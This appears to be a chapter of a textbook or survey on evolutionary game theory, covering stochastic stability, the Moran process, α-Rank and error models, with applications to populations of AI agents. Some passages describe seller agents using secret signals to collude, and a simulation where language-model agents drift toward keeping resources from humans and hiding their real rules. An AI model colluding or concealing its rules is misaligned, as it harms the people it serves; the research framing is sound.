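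Not every proper equilibrium is an ESS. The three-quarters mixture in the stag hunt is proper because neither action is a worse mistake than the other, but a few extra stag hunters can start the population moving towards everyone hunting stag.

So far every player has been in the same position, but many agents have distinct roles, such as buyer and seller, and can act differently in each. Selten (1978, journal version 1980) showed in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* that an ESS must then be a strict equilibrium. Geritz (2011) gives a short proof. Suppose another way of selling does equally well against the usual buyers. A mutant that differs only when it sells will buy like everyone else, so no seller ever meets an unusual buyer. The mutant therefore earns exactly as much as the incumbents, but the tie-break requires it to earn less.

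In the entry game, this leaves only the equilibrium in which the other firm enters and the incumbent does not fight. However, Weibull shows that in a similar game the replicator dynamics can carry a population to the other equilibrium. Potential entrants may learn to stay out before all the incumbents have learned not to fight. Once nobody enters, planning to fight no longer lowers an incumbent's payoff, so selection stops acting against it. A threat can therefore last a long time without being an ESS, although chance changes among the incumbents could still gradually eliminate it.

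### Small populations and the Moran process

The replicator equation leaves out luck, which matters when there are only a few dozen agents. In the Moran process, named after the statistician P. A. P. Moran, a population of $N$ agents changes by one agent at a time:

1. Each agent plays all the others, and its average payoff is $\pi$.
2. Its fitness is $1 - w + w\pi$, where $w$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the game matters for who gets copied.
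3. Chance picks one agent to copy, with probability proportional to fitness.
4. The copy replaces an agent picked at random, and the process repeats until everyone uses the same strategy.

The fixation probability $\rho$ is the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over the whole population. If $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the fitness of mutants and residents when there are $i$ mutants,

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\prod_{i=1}^{k} g_i/f_i}.$$

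The ratio $g_i/f_i$ is the chance of losing a mutant at the next step divided by the chance of gaining one. If the mutant is no better or worse than the residents, every ratio is 1 and $\rho$ is $1/N$. The same answer follows from symmetry, since one of the $N$ original agents must eventually become the ancestor of all, and each is equally likely to do so. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), count selection as favouring a mutant strategy replacing the resident one if $\rho$ is greater than $1/N$.

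With ten hunters and $w$ at 0.1, the benchmark is 10%. By the formula, a lone hare hunter has a 12.3% chance of taking over a stag-hunting population, while a lone stag hunter has a 4.4% chance of taking over a hare-hunting one. Selection therefore favours hare replacing stag, even though stag is an ESS.

Nowak and colleagues found that selection favours a mutant strategy replacing the resident one if the mutants start earning more than the residents before they make up a third of the population. This one-third law applies when the population is large, selection is weak, and each strategy is the best reply to itself. Hare starts earning more at a quarter of the population and stag at three-quarters, so selection favours hare replacing stag but not stag replacing hare. For weak selection, they also give an exact condition for each population size, which leads to the same result at every size.

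*The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) explains why the threshold is one third. Most invasions fail early, while mutants are still scarce. If we count only the steps that change the number of mutants, agents of both kinds meet residents twice as often as they meet mutants over the course of an invasion. When hare invades stag, a stag hunter therefore earns 4 in two-thirds of its meetings and 0 in the rest, an average of 2.67, while a hare hunter earns 3. When stag invades hare, a stag hunter averages 1.33 and a hare hunter still earns 3.

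The law can also favour cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma without mistakes, tit-for-tat earns the same as grim trigger, whether each plays against itself or against always defect. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, tit-for-tat earns more than always defect once it makes up more than one-seventeenth of a large population, so selection favours it replacing always defect. Nowak and colleagues' condition for weak selection holds in populations of four or more agents.

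Stronger selection protects both incumbents. With 200 hunters and $w$ still at 0.1, the benchmark is 0.5%, but a lone hare hunter takes over only about 0.23% of the time, and a lone stag hunter less than once in ten billion attempts. Ohtsuki and colleagues showed that as $N$ times $w$ grows, a mutant strategy needs a larger basin of attraction to beat the benchmark. The one-third law is therefore a better guide when payoffs have little influence on which agents get copied than when an operator always copies the top earner. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* also suggests that no similar rule may hold when population size fluctuates, as the number of deployed agents often does.

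In very small groups, a mutant can also get ahead by hurting others more than itself. If one of four stag hunters switches to hare, its payoff falls from 4 to 3, but the other three drop to an average of 2.67. The hunter who switched is now the top earner, so the others may copy it. With six or more hunters, those who stay with stag still earn more than the one who switches. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, call strategies that gain in this way spiteful. A developer who ranks a handful of agents against one another and keeps the best could therefore select for harming rivals. If the agents are sellers, this might help buyers, since a seller can improve its rank with a price cut that costs its rivals more than itself.

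### One mutant at a time

Stag and hare both pass the ESS test, so we cannot use it to choose between them. Some games have no ESS, including rock-paper-scissors and the repeated prisoner's dilemma with pure strategies and no mistakes.

Communication can favor stag over hare. Weibull describes work on coordination games in which players exchange free messages before they act. Suppose a hare-hunting population never uses one of the available messages. Mutants can send it as a password, hunt stag with anyone who also sends it, and hunt hare with everyone else. They earn 3 against the incumbents and 4 among themselves, so hare is no longer an ESS. Sellers who meet repeatedly might also use a password to find others willing to collude.

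The password fails if the incumbents already choose at random among all the messages. With ten messages, a mutant would mistake an incumbent for a fellow mutant one time in ten and hunt stag alone. It would come out ahead only if mutants made up more than about 23% of the population, compared with 75% without messages.

The test also assumes that only one kind of mutant is present. In Myerson's game, mutants playing $a$ can invade a population playing $b$, but not while there are more than half as many mutants playing $c$ as playing $a$. Mutants playing $c$ do so badly that they would soon disappear, so new ones would have to keep arriving to block the invasion.

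As Weibull points out, the definition treats mutations as so rare that the population recovers from each before the next occurs. If mutations come faster, mutants can accumulate until their share of the population exceeds the invasion barrier.

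## Stochastic stability under noise that never stops

Mistakes that never stop will eventually carry a population across any invasion barrier, and later mistakes may carry it back. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, therefore looked for the states where a population still spends a noticeable share of its time as mistakes become very rare. They showed that this kind of stability differs from that of an ESS and from that of an attractor, a state that a noise-free process returns to after a small push.

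Two papers from 1993 applied the idea to coordination games. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, strategies that are currently doing well spread through a fixed population, with occasional mutations. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, different players meet each time. Each player sees an incomplete record of what earlier players did and usually chooses the best reply to it, but occasionally errs.

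Both models are Markov chains, in which the chance of moving to a new state depends only on the current one. Let $P_e(s,s')$ be the probability that the population moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ in one period when each agent errs with probability $e$. If mistakes can take the population from any state to any other, exactly one probability distribution $\pi_e$ satisfies

$$\pi_e(s') = \sum_s \pi_e(s)\,P_e(s,s').$$

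This is the stationary distribution $\pi_e$, which gives the long-run share of time the population spends in each state, wherever it started. Without mistakes, the starting point matters forever, because a population in which everyone plays stag stays that way. As $e$ shrinks towards zero, $\pi_e$ usually concentrates on a few states. The states whose share does not shrink to zero are called stochastically stable.

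### Twenty-one stag hunters

Suppose 21 hunters play the stag hunt from the first section, with payoffs of 4 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting it alone and 3 for hunting hare. Every period, each hunter looks at the share of the whole population that hunted stag last period and chooses the best reply to it. With probability $e$, independently of the others, the hunter does the opposite.

Stag is the better choice when more than three quarters hunted it, which here means at least 16 of the 21. If everyone is hunting hare, 16 hunters must err in the same period before stag becomes the best reply. If everyone is hunting stag, six errors are enough, because they leave only 15 stag hunters. The chance of leaving stag in a given period is therefore

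$$q_{\text{stag}} = \sum_{k=6}^{21}\binom{21}{k}e^k(1-e)^{21-k},$$

and the chance of leaving hare, $q_{\text{hare}}$, is the same sum starting from $k=16$. The average waiting times are one divided by these probabilities.

| Error rate | Average wait to leave stag | Average wait to leave hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 2,300 periods | about 4 × 10¹⁶ periods |
| 0.01 | about 21 million periods | about 5 × 10²⁷ periods |

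In the long run, the share of time spent at stag is $q_{\text{hare}}/(q_{\text{hare}}+q_{\text{stag}})$, or about one period in 18 trillion at an error rate of $e = 0.05$. Leaving hare takes ten more errors than leaving stag, so when $e$ is small the share is roughly proportional to $e^{10}$ and goes to zero as errors become rarer. Hare is therefore the only stochastically stable state, even though both equilibria are strict and both are ESSs.

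Stochastic stability can be a poor guide to a particular deployment because the waiting times can be so long. If a period is one day, the population leaves stag after about six years on average at the higher error rate and after about 57,000 years at the lower one. Larger populations take even longer. With 100 hunters and an error rate of 0.05, leaving stag takes 26 simultaneous errors, which happens about once in 370 billion periods. Sandholm points out that a large population approximately follows its expected path over any fixed span of time, but not over an infinite one. For a large population of agents that rarely make errors, the starting point is usually the better guide to their behaviour next year. The waits can be much shorter when agents respond only to a few neighbours or when their errors are correlated.

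One faulty agent also shortens these waits. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) analyses a learning rule with one confused or stubborn player, whose moves it does not count as mistakes. If one of the 21 hunters always hunts hare, only five of the other 20 need to err for the group to leave stag. At an error rate of 0.01, this cuts the average wait from 21 million periods to about 730,000.

### When noise favours the better equilibrium

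The same count works for any symmetric game with two strict equilibria. Suppose action $A$ earns $a$ against $A$ and $b$ against $B$, while action $B$ earns $c$ against $A$ and $d$ against $B$, with $a>c$ and $d>b$. Then $A$ is the better reply when the share playing it exceeds

$$x^* = \frac{d-b}{(a-c)+(d-b)}.$$

In a population of $N$, leaving $B$ takes about $x^*N$ mistakes and leaving $A$ takes about $(1-x^*)N$. Noise therefore favours $B$ when $x^*$ is above one half, or equivalently when $d-b>a-c$, which is also the condition for $B$ to be risk-dominant. Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved that in large populations the long-run equilibrium is the risk-dominant one. In small populations, rounding can produce ties.

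Noise favours the payoff-dominant equilibrium only if it is also risk-dominant. In the stag hunt, this depends on how much a hare is worth. If hare paid 1.9 instead of 3, it would take ten errors to move the hunters from hare to stag and twelve to move them back, so they would spend nearly all their time at stag. Noise favours stag when hare pays less than 2, half the payoff from a shared stag. Kandori, Mailath and Rob also point out that the two criteria always agree when both actions have the same worst-case payoff. Suppose agents choose between two file formats and get 4 if both use the newer one, 3 if both use the older one and 0 if they differ. Either choice pays 0 at worst, so noise favours the newer format.

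A designer who wants agents to settle on the better outcome can therefore try to reduce the loss from failed cooperation or lower the payoff of playing safe. Raising the payoff of successful cooperation also helps, but only through its effect on $x^*$.

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma changes the payoffs enough to reverse the result. With a discount factor of 0.9 and only grim trigger and always defect to choose from, grim trigger has the same one-seventeenth threshold against always defect as tit-for-tat. In a population of 21, two errors are enough to move the population away from always defect, while it takes 20 to move it away from grim trigger. An error here means adopting the wrong strategy for a whole repeated game, not slipping in one round. Below a discount factor of 0.6, the threshold from the first section, always defect has the advantage. For sellers whose "cooperation" is a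 high price, continuing noise could therefore make collusion the long-run outcome if they value the future enough.

### Resistances and trees

With more than two equilibria, the most likely path from one to another may pass through a third, so comparing equilibria in pairs is not enough. Young's method handles this in four steps.

1. Find the recurrent classes of the process without mistakes. These are sets of states that the population cannot leave once it is inside, and within which it can get from any state to any other. In the stag hunt each uniform population is one.
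2. For each pair of classes, find the resistance, which is the least number of mistakes (or their least total cost) needed to move from the first to the second. More formally, if the probability of a step is roughly proportional to $e^r$ when $e$ is small, the step has resistance $r$, and the resistance of a path is the sum over its steps.
3. For each class, draw every possible tree of arrows in which each of the other classes has one outgoing arrow and all routes lead to the chosen class, called the root. Add up the resistances of the arrows.
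4. Compare the cheapest tree for each root. This lowest total is the root's stochastic potential, and the stochastically stable classes are those where it is smallest.

The trees come from an exact formula for stationary distributions. Each tree that leads to a class has a weight, which is the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows, and the class's long-run share is proportional to the sum of these weights. Each weight is roughly a constant times $e$ raised to the tree's total resistance, so when $e$ is tiny, the trees with the smallest total resistance outweigh all the others.

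*Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) gives a three-strategy game useful for trying this out. Here are one player's payoffs, with the strategies renamed.

| Your strategy | Other plays X | Other plays Y | Other plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Z | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

All three strategies are strict equilibria, and everyone does best if all play Z. Suppose ten agents play this game as the stag hunters did, each choosing the best reply to last period's population. From all-X, reaching either all-Y or all-Z takes four mistakes. From all-Y, reaching all-Z takes four and reaching all-X takes seven. From all-Z, reaching either of the others takes seven.

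The minimum-weight tree leading to Z uses an arrow from X and an arrow from Y, with a total weight of 4 + 4 = 8. The minimum-weight tree leading to X goes from Y to Z and then from Z to X, with a total of 4 + 7 = 11. The minimum for Y is also 11. Z has the smallest total, so it is stochastically stable. Z is also the best outcome here, but a stochastically stable outcome need not be the best one. Young also found that stochastic stability and risk dominance essentially agree in games with two actions but can differ in larger games.

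The number of trees grows very quickly with the number of classes. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison 2000) offers a shortcut, which is to compare a state's radius with its coradius. The radius is the least resistance needed to leave the state's basin of attraction, and the coradius is the greatest resistance that the population might need to overcome to reach the state from anywhere else. If the radius is larger, the state is the stochastically stable one, and the coradius limits how long the population takes to get there. In the three-strategy game, Z has a radius of 7 and a coradius of 4, so it is stochastically stable, and there is no need to compare trees. When the comparison is inconclusive, Ellison's modified coradius can help because it lowers the coradius to account for intermediate stable states along the way.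 A population can rest at each of these states, so a series of small steps happens much sooner than one large jump that requires the same number of mistakes.

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) finds another shortcut for its learning model. The resistance of a move in that model depends only on the state the agents are leaving, so the stable states are the ones hardest to leave. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) also uses Young's trees to find where a learning rule ends up.

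### Bold and cautious agents

Intermediate states can be traps as well as stepping stones. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, studied a stag hunt in which agents have the same payoffs but different attitudes to risk. An agent with risk parameter $\beta$ values an uncertain payoff $Z$ at

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta Z}\right].$$

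A positive $\beta$ gives extra weight to high payoffs, and a negative one to low payoffs. In the example, hunting hare gives a payoff of 2 if the other agent also hunts hare and 3 if the other hunts stag, while the payoffs for hunting stag are unchanged. Bold agents ($\beta=2$) make up 30% of the population and hunt stag whenever more than about 2% of the population does. The remaining 70% are cautious ($\beta=-0.5$) and hunt stag only once about 88% of the population does.

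This creates a third stable state, in which the bold agents hunt stag and the cautious ones hunt hare. The average payoff there is 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone hunts hare and 4 if everyone hunts stag. Yet it is the stochastically stable state, because its radius exceeds its coradius. About 28% of the population must err to leave it, while 2% is enough to reach it from all-hare and 12% from all-stag.

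A developer who controls some of the agents could make them bolder. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that this works if it reaches enough agents and changes them enough, but that more of one cannot fully make up for too little of the other. In the example, suppose the developer makes some of the cautious agents as bold as the rest. The population moves from the divided state to all-stag only if enough of the remaining cautious agents err to bring the bold share up to 88%. Noise favours all-stag only when the share that must err is smaller than the 12% needed for the reverse move, so about 76% of the population has to be bold. Making the bold agents even bolder does not lower that figure.

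### The rare-mutation limit

Agents who copy one another behave differently from agents who compute best replies. In the Moran process, one hare hunter can arrive and others can copy it over many steps, so the population can stop hunting stag without six mistakes in one period.

If mutations are rare enough, each mutant's strategy either takes over or disappears before the next mutant arrives. The population then spends almost all its time in uniform states, where everyone uses the same strategy. Fudenberg and Imhof proved that one can find the long-run shares from a much smaller Markov chain containing only these states. The probability of moving from all-$i$ to all-$j$ is

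$$\Lambda_{ij} = \mu_{ij}\,\rho_{ij},$$

where $\mu_{ij}$ is the relative rate at which $j$-mutants appear among $i$-players and $\rho_{ij}$ is the chance that one such mutant takes over. With three strategies and a population of 50, this replaces 1,326 possible states with three. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, extended the result to a wider class of copying processes.

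For two strategies with equal mutation rates, the share of time the population spends at each is proportional to that strategy's chance of taking over from the other. In the ten-hunter Moran example from the previous section, those chances were 12.3% for hare and 4.4% for stag, so the population spends about 26% of its time at stag. Stag does far better under this copying model with weak selection than under the best-reply model with rare mistakes, where the population spends almost no time at stag. With 200 hunters, the population spends nearly all its time at hare in the copying model too.

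The two models' predictions differ more for the game with X, Y and Z. Fudenberg and Imhof calculated the shares for a Moran process in which payoffs directly determine who gets copied.

| Population and mutation rates | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, equal rates | 71.6% | 6.1% | 22.3% |
| 50 agents, equal rates | 8.2% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| 10 agents, Y-players mutate 100 times less often | 10.1% | 86.7% | 3.2% |
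| 50 agents, Y-players mutate 100 times less often | 8.2% | 0.4% | 91.4% |

Ten agents who best-respond spend nearly all their time at Z when mistakes are rare, but ten who copy each other spend most of their time at X, the worst of the three equilibria. A lone Z-player among X-players earns 0.1 while the others average 1.11, so it usually disappears before anyone copies it and takes over only about 0.5% of the time. A lone X-player among Z-players earns 2 while the others average 3.57. Its relative disadvantage is much smaller, so it takes over more often, about 2.6% of the time.

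The lower half of the table shows that the models also respond differently to unequal mistake rates. If one kind of mistake is made a hundred times rarer than another, and the ratio stays fixed while both rates shrink, the long-run equilibrium does not change in the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, but it can change completely in the copying model with a fixed population.

The approximation also requires mutations to be rare enough that a takeover usually finishes before the next mutation. *How small are small mutation rates?* shows that for most two-strategy games, a mutation rate below $1/(N\ln N)$ is low enough, which is about 0.2% for 100 agents. The exception is a game in which each strategy is the best reply to the other, because mutants and residents can then coexist for an extremely long time. The mutation rate must then be below $N^{-1/2}e^{-N}$. For 100 agents that is less than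 one in $10^{44}$, so no real system would satisfy it.

### Ranking trained agents with α-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) uses the rare-mutation chain to rank AI agents by how much of the time an evolving population would use them. Ranking agents by average win rate can mislead when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Nash equilibria are another possible basis for ranking, but they are hard to compute in large games, there may be many of them, and learning agents may never reach one.

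Their method first treats each trained agent as a single strategy in a larger game. The agents play one another, and the evaluator records their average payoffs. The method then imagines a separate population of $m$ individuals for each player's seat, with everyone in a population using the same agent. A mutant that uses a different agent appears in one population. If it earns $\Delta$ more than the residents, given what the other populations are using, it takes over with probability

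$$\rho = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}},$$

or $1/m$ if $\Delta$ is zero. These probabilities define a chain over all combinations of agents, and its stationary distribution gives the ranking.

The ranking intensity, $\alpha$, sets how strongly individuals prefer to copy others with higher payoffs. Suppose one of two agents wins 60% of their games, payoffs are win rates, and $m$ is 50. In the single-population version, the population spends 73% of its time on the stronger agent when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and over 99.99% when $\alpha$ is 1. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing. In rock-paper-scissors, the population spends a third of its time on each move, so the method can represent a cycle without ranking one move above the others. Omidshafiei and colleagues also applied it to agents for Go, poker and simulated football, among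 others.

An agent can rank high without being good to have around. In the stag hunt with two seats, $m$ at 50 and $\alpha$ at 0.1, the formula predicts about 18,000 times as much time with a pair of hare hunters as with a pair of stag hunters. Raising $\alpha$ widens the gap. As in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, the risk-dominant equilibrium ranks first even though both players would earn more in the other one. In the single-population version, what two copies of an agent earn together has no effect on the ranking, because the formula compares only what the mutant and a resident earn when they play each other. This version would therefore rank the newer and older file formats equally. An evaluator who cares about cooperation should report the payoffs alongside the ranks, including payoffs to anyone outside the game.

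Later work dealt mostly with practical limits. If each of six seats can hold any of ten agents, the chain has a million states. *α^α-Rank* (2019) uses stochastic optimisation to handle larger problems, and *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) considers payoffs that evaluators must estimate from a sample of games. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies the method to games that unfold over time.

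*Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) uses α-Rank to compare agents that take part in dialogues. It recalculates the ranking on many random resamples of the matches and leaves two agents unordered if their ranges overlap substantially. If α-Rank's process spends nearly all its time on one agent, the paper treats that agent as a champion that beats most opponents. Hare is a champion in this sense in the stag hunt, since it earns 3 when it meets stag, which earns 0, but two hare players still earn less than two stag players. This matters less in competitive games, for which α-Rank is still best suited. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used it with a second rating method to compare search algorithms written by language models with 15 established ones, on more than 400 games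 and other environments.

### Can a population of AI agents keep serving people?

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) uses the rare-mutation chain as an evolutionary baseline for language-model agents. In this baseline, 100 imagined players have four possible strategies and copy one another. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, uses stochastic stability to help design instructions for language-model agents.

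In Chassang's simulated economy, language-model agents grow hops or barley and trade to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in acquiring more farms. Every agent follows a short written constitution, which its trading partners can read and which it revises after each round. Giving beer away slows an agent's expansion, so selection works against generosity. Unlike hunters who share a stag, the agents gain nothing as a group from sustaining this cooperation, because the benefit goes to humans.

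Agents that simply shared with humans soon lost out to selfish ones. Chassang then considered agents that also refuse to trade with anyone who does not both share and enforce the same rule. In the mathematical model, a large population of these enforcers can resist a rare mutant. But such a population is not stochastically stable, because enforcers in the minority give beer away and have few partners to trade with. Their basin of attraction is smaller than that of selfish agents. In the simulations, sharing lasted longer under this rule than under simple generosity, but it collapsed steeply once selfish agents became common enough.

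The more durable design was less strict. Its agents share and exclude others only when enough of the population does the same, so they don't ruin themselves when outnumbered. With suitable settings they are stochastically stable in the model, and in the simulations they sustained a higher level of sharing for longer than the alternatives did. However, humans get nothing from these agents while the agents are in the minority. The design also depends on agents being able to read one another's real constitutions before they trade, which a selfish agent would have good reason to prevent.

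## How the kind of noise changes which equilibrium is selected

We can tell which equilibrium lasts by counting the mistakes needed to leave each one, but only if agents err about equally often in all of them. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, dropped that assumption. They argued that if mistakes are experiments, agents who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to make them. Agents in a worse equilibrium might experiment in the hope of reaching the better one.

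"Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations" (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) lets the error rate depend on the state of the population. It proves that any long-run distribution that is possible without errors can be approximated as closely as one likes by choosing suitable error rates that all go to zero. This holds for almost any way in which errors might affect behaviour. In the stag hunt, all-stag and all-hare both last forever without errors, so suitable error rates can make either of them stochastically stable, or divide the population's time between them in any proportion.

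### Stag hunters who err less when they do well

Among the 21 hunters from the previous section, six must err at once to leave stag, and sixteen to leave hare. Suppose each hunter errs with probability $e$ when hare is the best reply, and with the smaller probability $e^a$, where $a > 1$, when stag is the best reply. For small $e$, the chance of leaving stag is then roughly proportional to $e^{6a}$, and the chance of leaving hare to $e^{16}$. Stag is the stochastically stable state when $6a > 16$, or $a > 8/3$. In a large population the threshold is 3, because leaving hare takes three times as many errors as leaving stag.

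For stag to be selected as errors become rare, the ratio of the higher error rate to the lower one must grow without bound, as it does in Myerson's definition of a proper equilibrium. Suppose the ratio is instead fixed, with the hunters erring 1,000 times less often when stag is the best reply. In the long run, they spend over 99.99% of their time at stag if the higher error rate is 5%, but only about 0.4% if it is 1%, and this share goes to zero as errors become rarer still.

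Bergin and Lipman also cite work by Lawrence Blume in which errors in a state become rarer the more often the population visits it. Many outcomes can then last, because a state that the population happens to visit often early on becomes hard to leave. Learning programs that explore less in familiar situations could get stuck in the same way.

Bergin and Lipman concluded that economists needed a theory of where errors come from. Most later theories tie errors either to how much an agent would lose by making one or to how well the agent is already doing. These two approaches favor different equilibria in the stag hunt. Errors that depend on the loss are rarer at hare, where a mistake loses a hunter 3, than at stag, where it loses only 1. But hunters earn more at stag, so errors that depend on how well they are doing are rarer there.

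### Errors that depend on the loss

van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, assumed that players can avoid mistakes by making an effort. If a lapse would cost a player $l$ on average, the player chooses its lapse probability $\varepsilon$ to minimise

$$\varepsilon\, l + \delta\, v(\varepsilon),$$

where $v$ is the effort of keeping lapses that rare and $\delta$ is the weight the player puts on effort. With one of their examples, $v(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon-\ln\varepsilon$, the best choice is $\varepsilon = \delta/(\delta+l)$.

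If a hunter picks either action at random during a lapse, a lapse lowers the hunter's payoff by an average of 0.5 at stag and 1.5 at hare. With $\delta$ at 0.01, hunters lapse about 2% of the time at stag and 0.7% at hare. Stag was already the easier equilibrium to leave, and the mistakes that lead away from it are now also more common. The same happens in every symmetric two-action coordination game, because a mistake always lowers the payoff more at the risk-dominant equilibrium. As $\delta$ shrinks, the ratio of the two lapse rates approaches 3 instead of growing without bound, so the number of mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium still determines which one is selected.

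In games where the players have different roles, van Damme and Weibull need two further conditions: the players' effort costs must be similar, and the cost functions must not be ones for which a slightly larger loss can make mistakes vastly rarer. Their example shows why the first condition is needed. Suppose two groups must settle on one of two conventions, and each group gets 2 from its favourite and 1 from the other. If only the second group makes mistakes, its members must err in two thirds of the sampled rounds to dislodge the first group's favourite but in only one third to dislodge their own, so the first group gets the convention it prefers.

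*Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) attributes the return of risk dominance to the assumption that players consider their payoff losses when choosing how often to err, rather than to the effort costs. If players cared about the level of their payoffs instead, stag hunters would have more reason to be careful than hare hunters.

Log-linear learning also ties errors to losses. Agents revise their actions one at a time, using the softmax rule on the payoffs they would get against the current population. Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, gives a formula for the long-run share of time $\pi(M)$ in which $M$ of $N$ agents play a given action. With $\Delta(p)$ as that action's payoff advantage when a share $p$ of the others play it, and $\tau$ as the temperature,

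$$\log\frac{\pi(M)}{\pi(0)} = \log\binom{N}{M} + \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\Delta\!\left(\frac{m}{N-1}\right).$$

The sum on the right is called the potential. When one agent switches, the potential changes by exactly what that agent gains or loses. The equilibria are therefore its local peaks, and at low temperatures the population spends nearly all its time at the highest peak. In the stag hunt $\Delta(p)=4p-3$, so with 21 hunters the potential is −21 at all-stag and 0 at all-hare. At a temperature of 0.5, the population spends $e^{-42}$ times as long at all-stag as at all-hare, which is less than a billionth of a billionth.

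A rule is symmetric if any given advantage for stag tilts the odds towards stag exactly as much as the same advantage for hare tilts them towards hare. Softmax and uniform errors are both symmetric. Blume also showed that every symmetric rule selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in a large population, even if different agents use different symmetric rules. Any asymmetric rule selects the other equilibrium in some game.

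Symmetric rules can still select different equilibria when payoffs are not linear in the number of users. In one of Blume's examples, an agent who joins a network loses $A$ if nobody else has joined and gains $B$ if everybody has, and the benefit rises with the square of the share who have joined. Uniform errors lead everyone to join if $B$ is more than three times $A$, while log-linear learning does so if $B$ is more than twice $A$. If $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 2.5, only the log-linear learners end up in the network.

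An apparent mistake can also be a sensible choice by someone with unusual payoffs. In *Adaptive Play by Idiosyncratic Agents*, Myatt and Wallace (2002) replace one agent at a time with a newcomer whose payoffs differ randomly from the average. With only two hunters, one unusual newcomer is enough to upset either equilibrium, so the outcome depends only on how likely such newcomers are. On average, stag is better by 1 when the partner hunts stag, and hare is better by 3 when the partner hunts hare. By their formula, the stag equilibrium is selected if hare's advantage varies more than three times as much between newcomers as stag's.

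### Errors that depend on how well an agent is doing

In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) studied agents that review their strategies by comparing their recent average payoff, plus a random shock, with a fixed aspiration level. If the total falls short, the agent copies the strategy of a randomly chosen agent, occasionally making an error.

The aspiration level can determine which equilibrium is selected. Suppose the stag hunters aspire to 3.5 and the shocks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25. A hunter who reviews its strategy then abandons it 98% of the time when everyone hunts hare, but only 2% of the time when everyone hunts stag. In a large population with rare copying errors, this rule selects stag. If the hunters aspire to only 2, it selects hare, because they are satisfied with the payoff of 3 from hare.

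Imitation can favour stag even when agents have no aspirations. Van Damme and Weibull mention a 1996 model by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which agents meet only a few partners and then imitate successful actions. It selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium even when the other is risk-dominant. Suppose 20 hunters pair off at random once a round and then copy whichever action earned more on average. If everyone has been hunting hare and two of them hunt stag by mistake and happen to meet, stag earns 4 and everyone copies it. Moving from stag to hare takes at least five mistakes. Agents who responded to the whole population's behaviour would keep hunting hare after the two mistakes, because it would still be the better reply.

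Agents can also experiment more when their payoffs are low. Pradelski and Young (2012) showed that such a trial-and-error rule can select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff if the game has a pure equilibrium. In *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, Yang and Wu (2025) study a rule that selects the equilibrium best for the worst-off player.

### Testing beliefs and exploring when dissatisfied

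In Yang and Wu's rule, each player holds a belief about how often the others take each action. Time is divided into long epochs, and each epoch goes as follows:

1. Each player computes a softmax reply to its belief and plays it for the whole epoch, while recording what the others do.
2. With some fixed probability, the player tests its belief against the record. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance plus a margin for sampling error, it discards the belief and draws a new one at random.
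3. If the belief passes the test, the player may still explore by drawing a new belief. It does this with probability $\xi^{f_i(U_i)}$, where $\xi$ is a small number, $U_i$ is the payoff the player expects and $f_i$ is an increasing function.

In the simplest case, $f_i(U_i)=U_i$. If $\xi$ is 0.01, a player then discards a sound belief once in 100 million tests at the stag equilibrium and once in a million at the hare equilibrium.

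When all beliefs are sound, play is close to a Nash equilibrium, and almost nothing changes until someone explores. The worst-off player is the most likely to do so. Its new belief may be wrong about the others and lead it to act in a way that contradicts their beliefs about it. Everyone's belief can then fail the test, and the players can land in any other equilibrium when they draw new ones. One act of exploration is therefore enough to leave any equilibrium for any other. The resistance of leaving equals the lowest $f_i(U_i)$ among the players, and the stochastically stable states are those that solve

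$$\max_{\text{sound states}}\ \min_i f_i(U_i).$$

The rule selects stag in the stag hunt because the worst-off player gets 4 when both hunt stag and 3 when both hunt hare. The payoff of 0 for hunting stag alone no longer affects the selection. The rule would select stag even if hare paid 3.9, whereas uniform errors select it only when hare pays less than 2.

The equilibrium with the highest minimum payoff need not have the highest total. If one equilibrium gives the two players 10 and 2 and another gives them 3 and 3, the minimum-payoff rule selects the second, while a rule that maximises total payoff selects the first. The minimum-payoff rule also depends on comparing payoffs between players. Adding 5 to all of the second player's payoffs changes nobody's incentives, but the payoffs become 10 and 7 in the first equilibrium and 3 and 8 in the second, so the minimum-payoff rule now selects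 the first.

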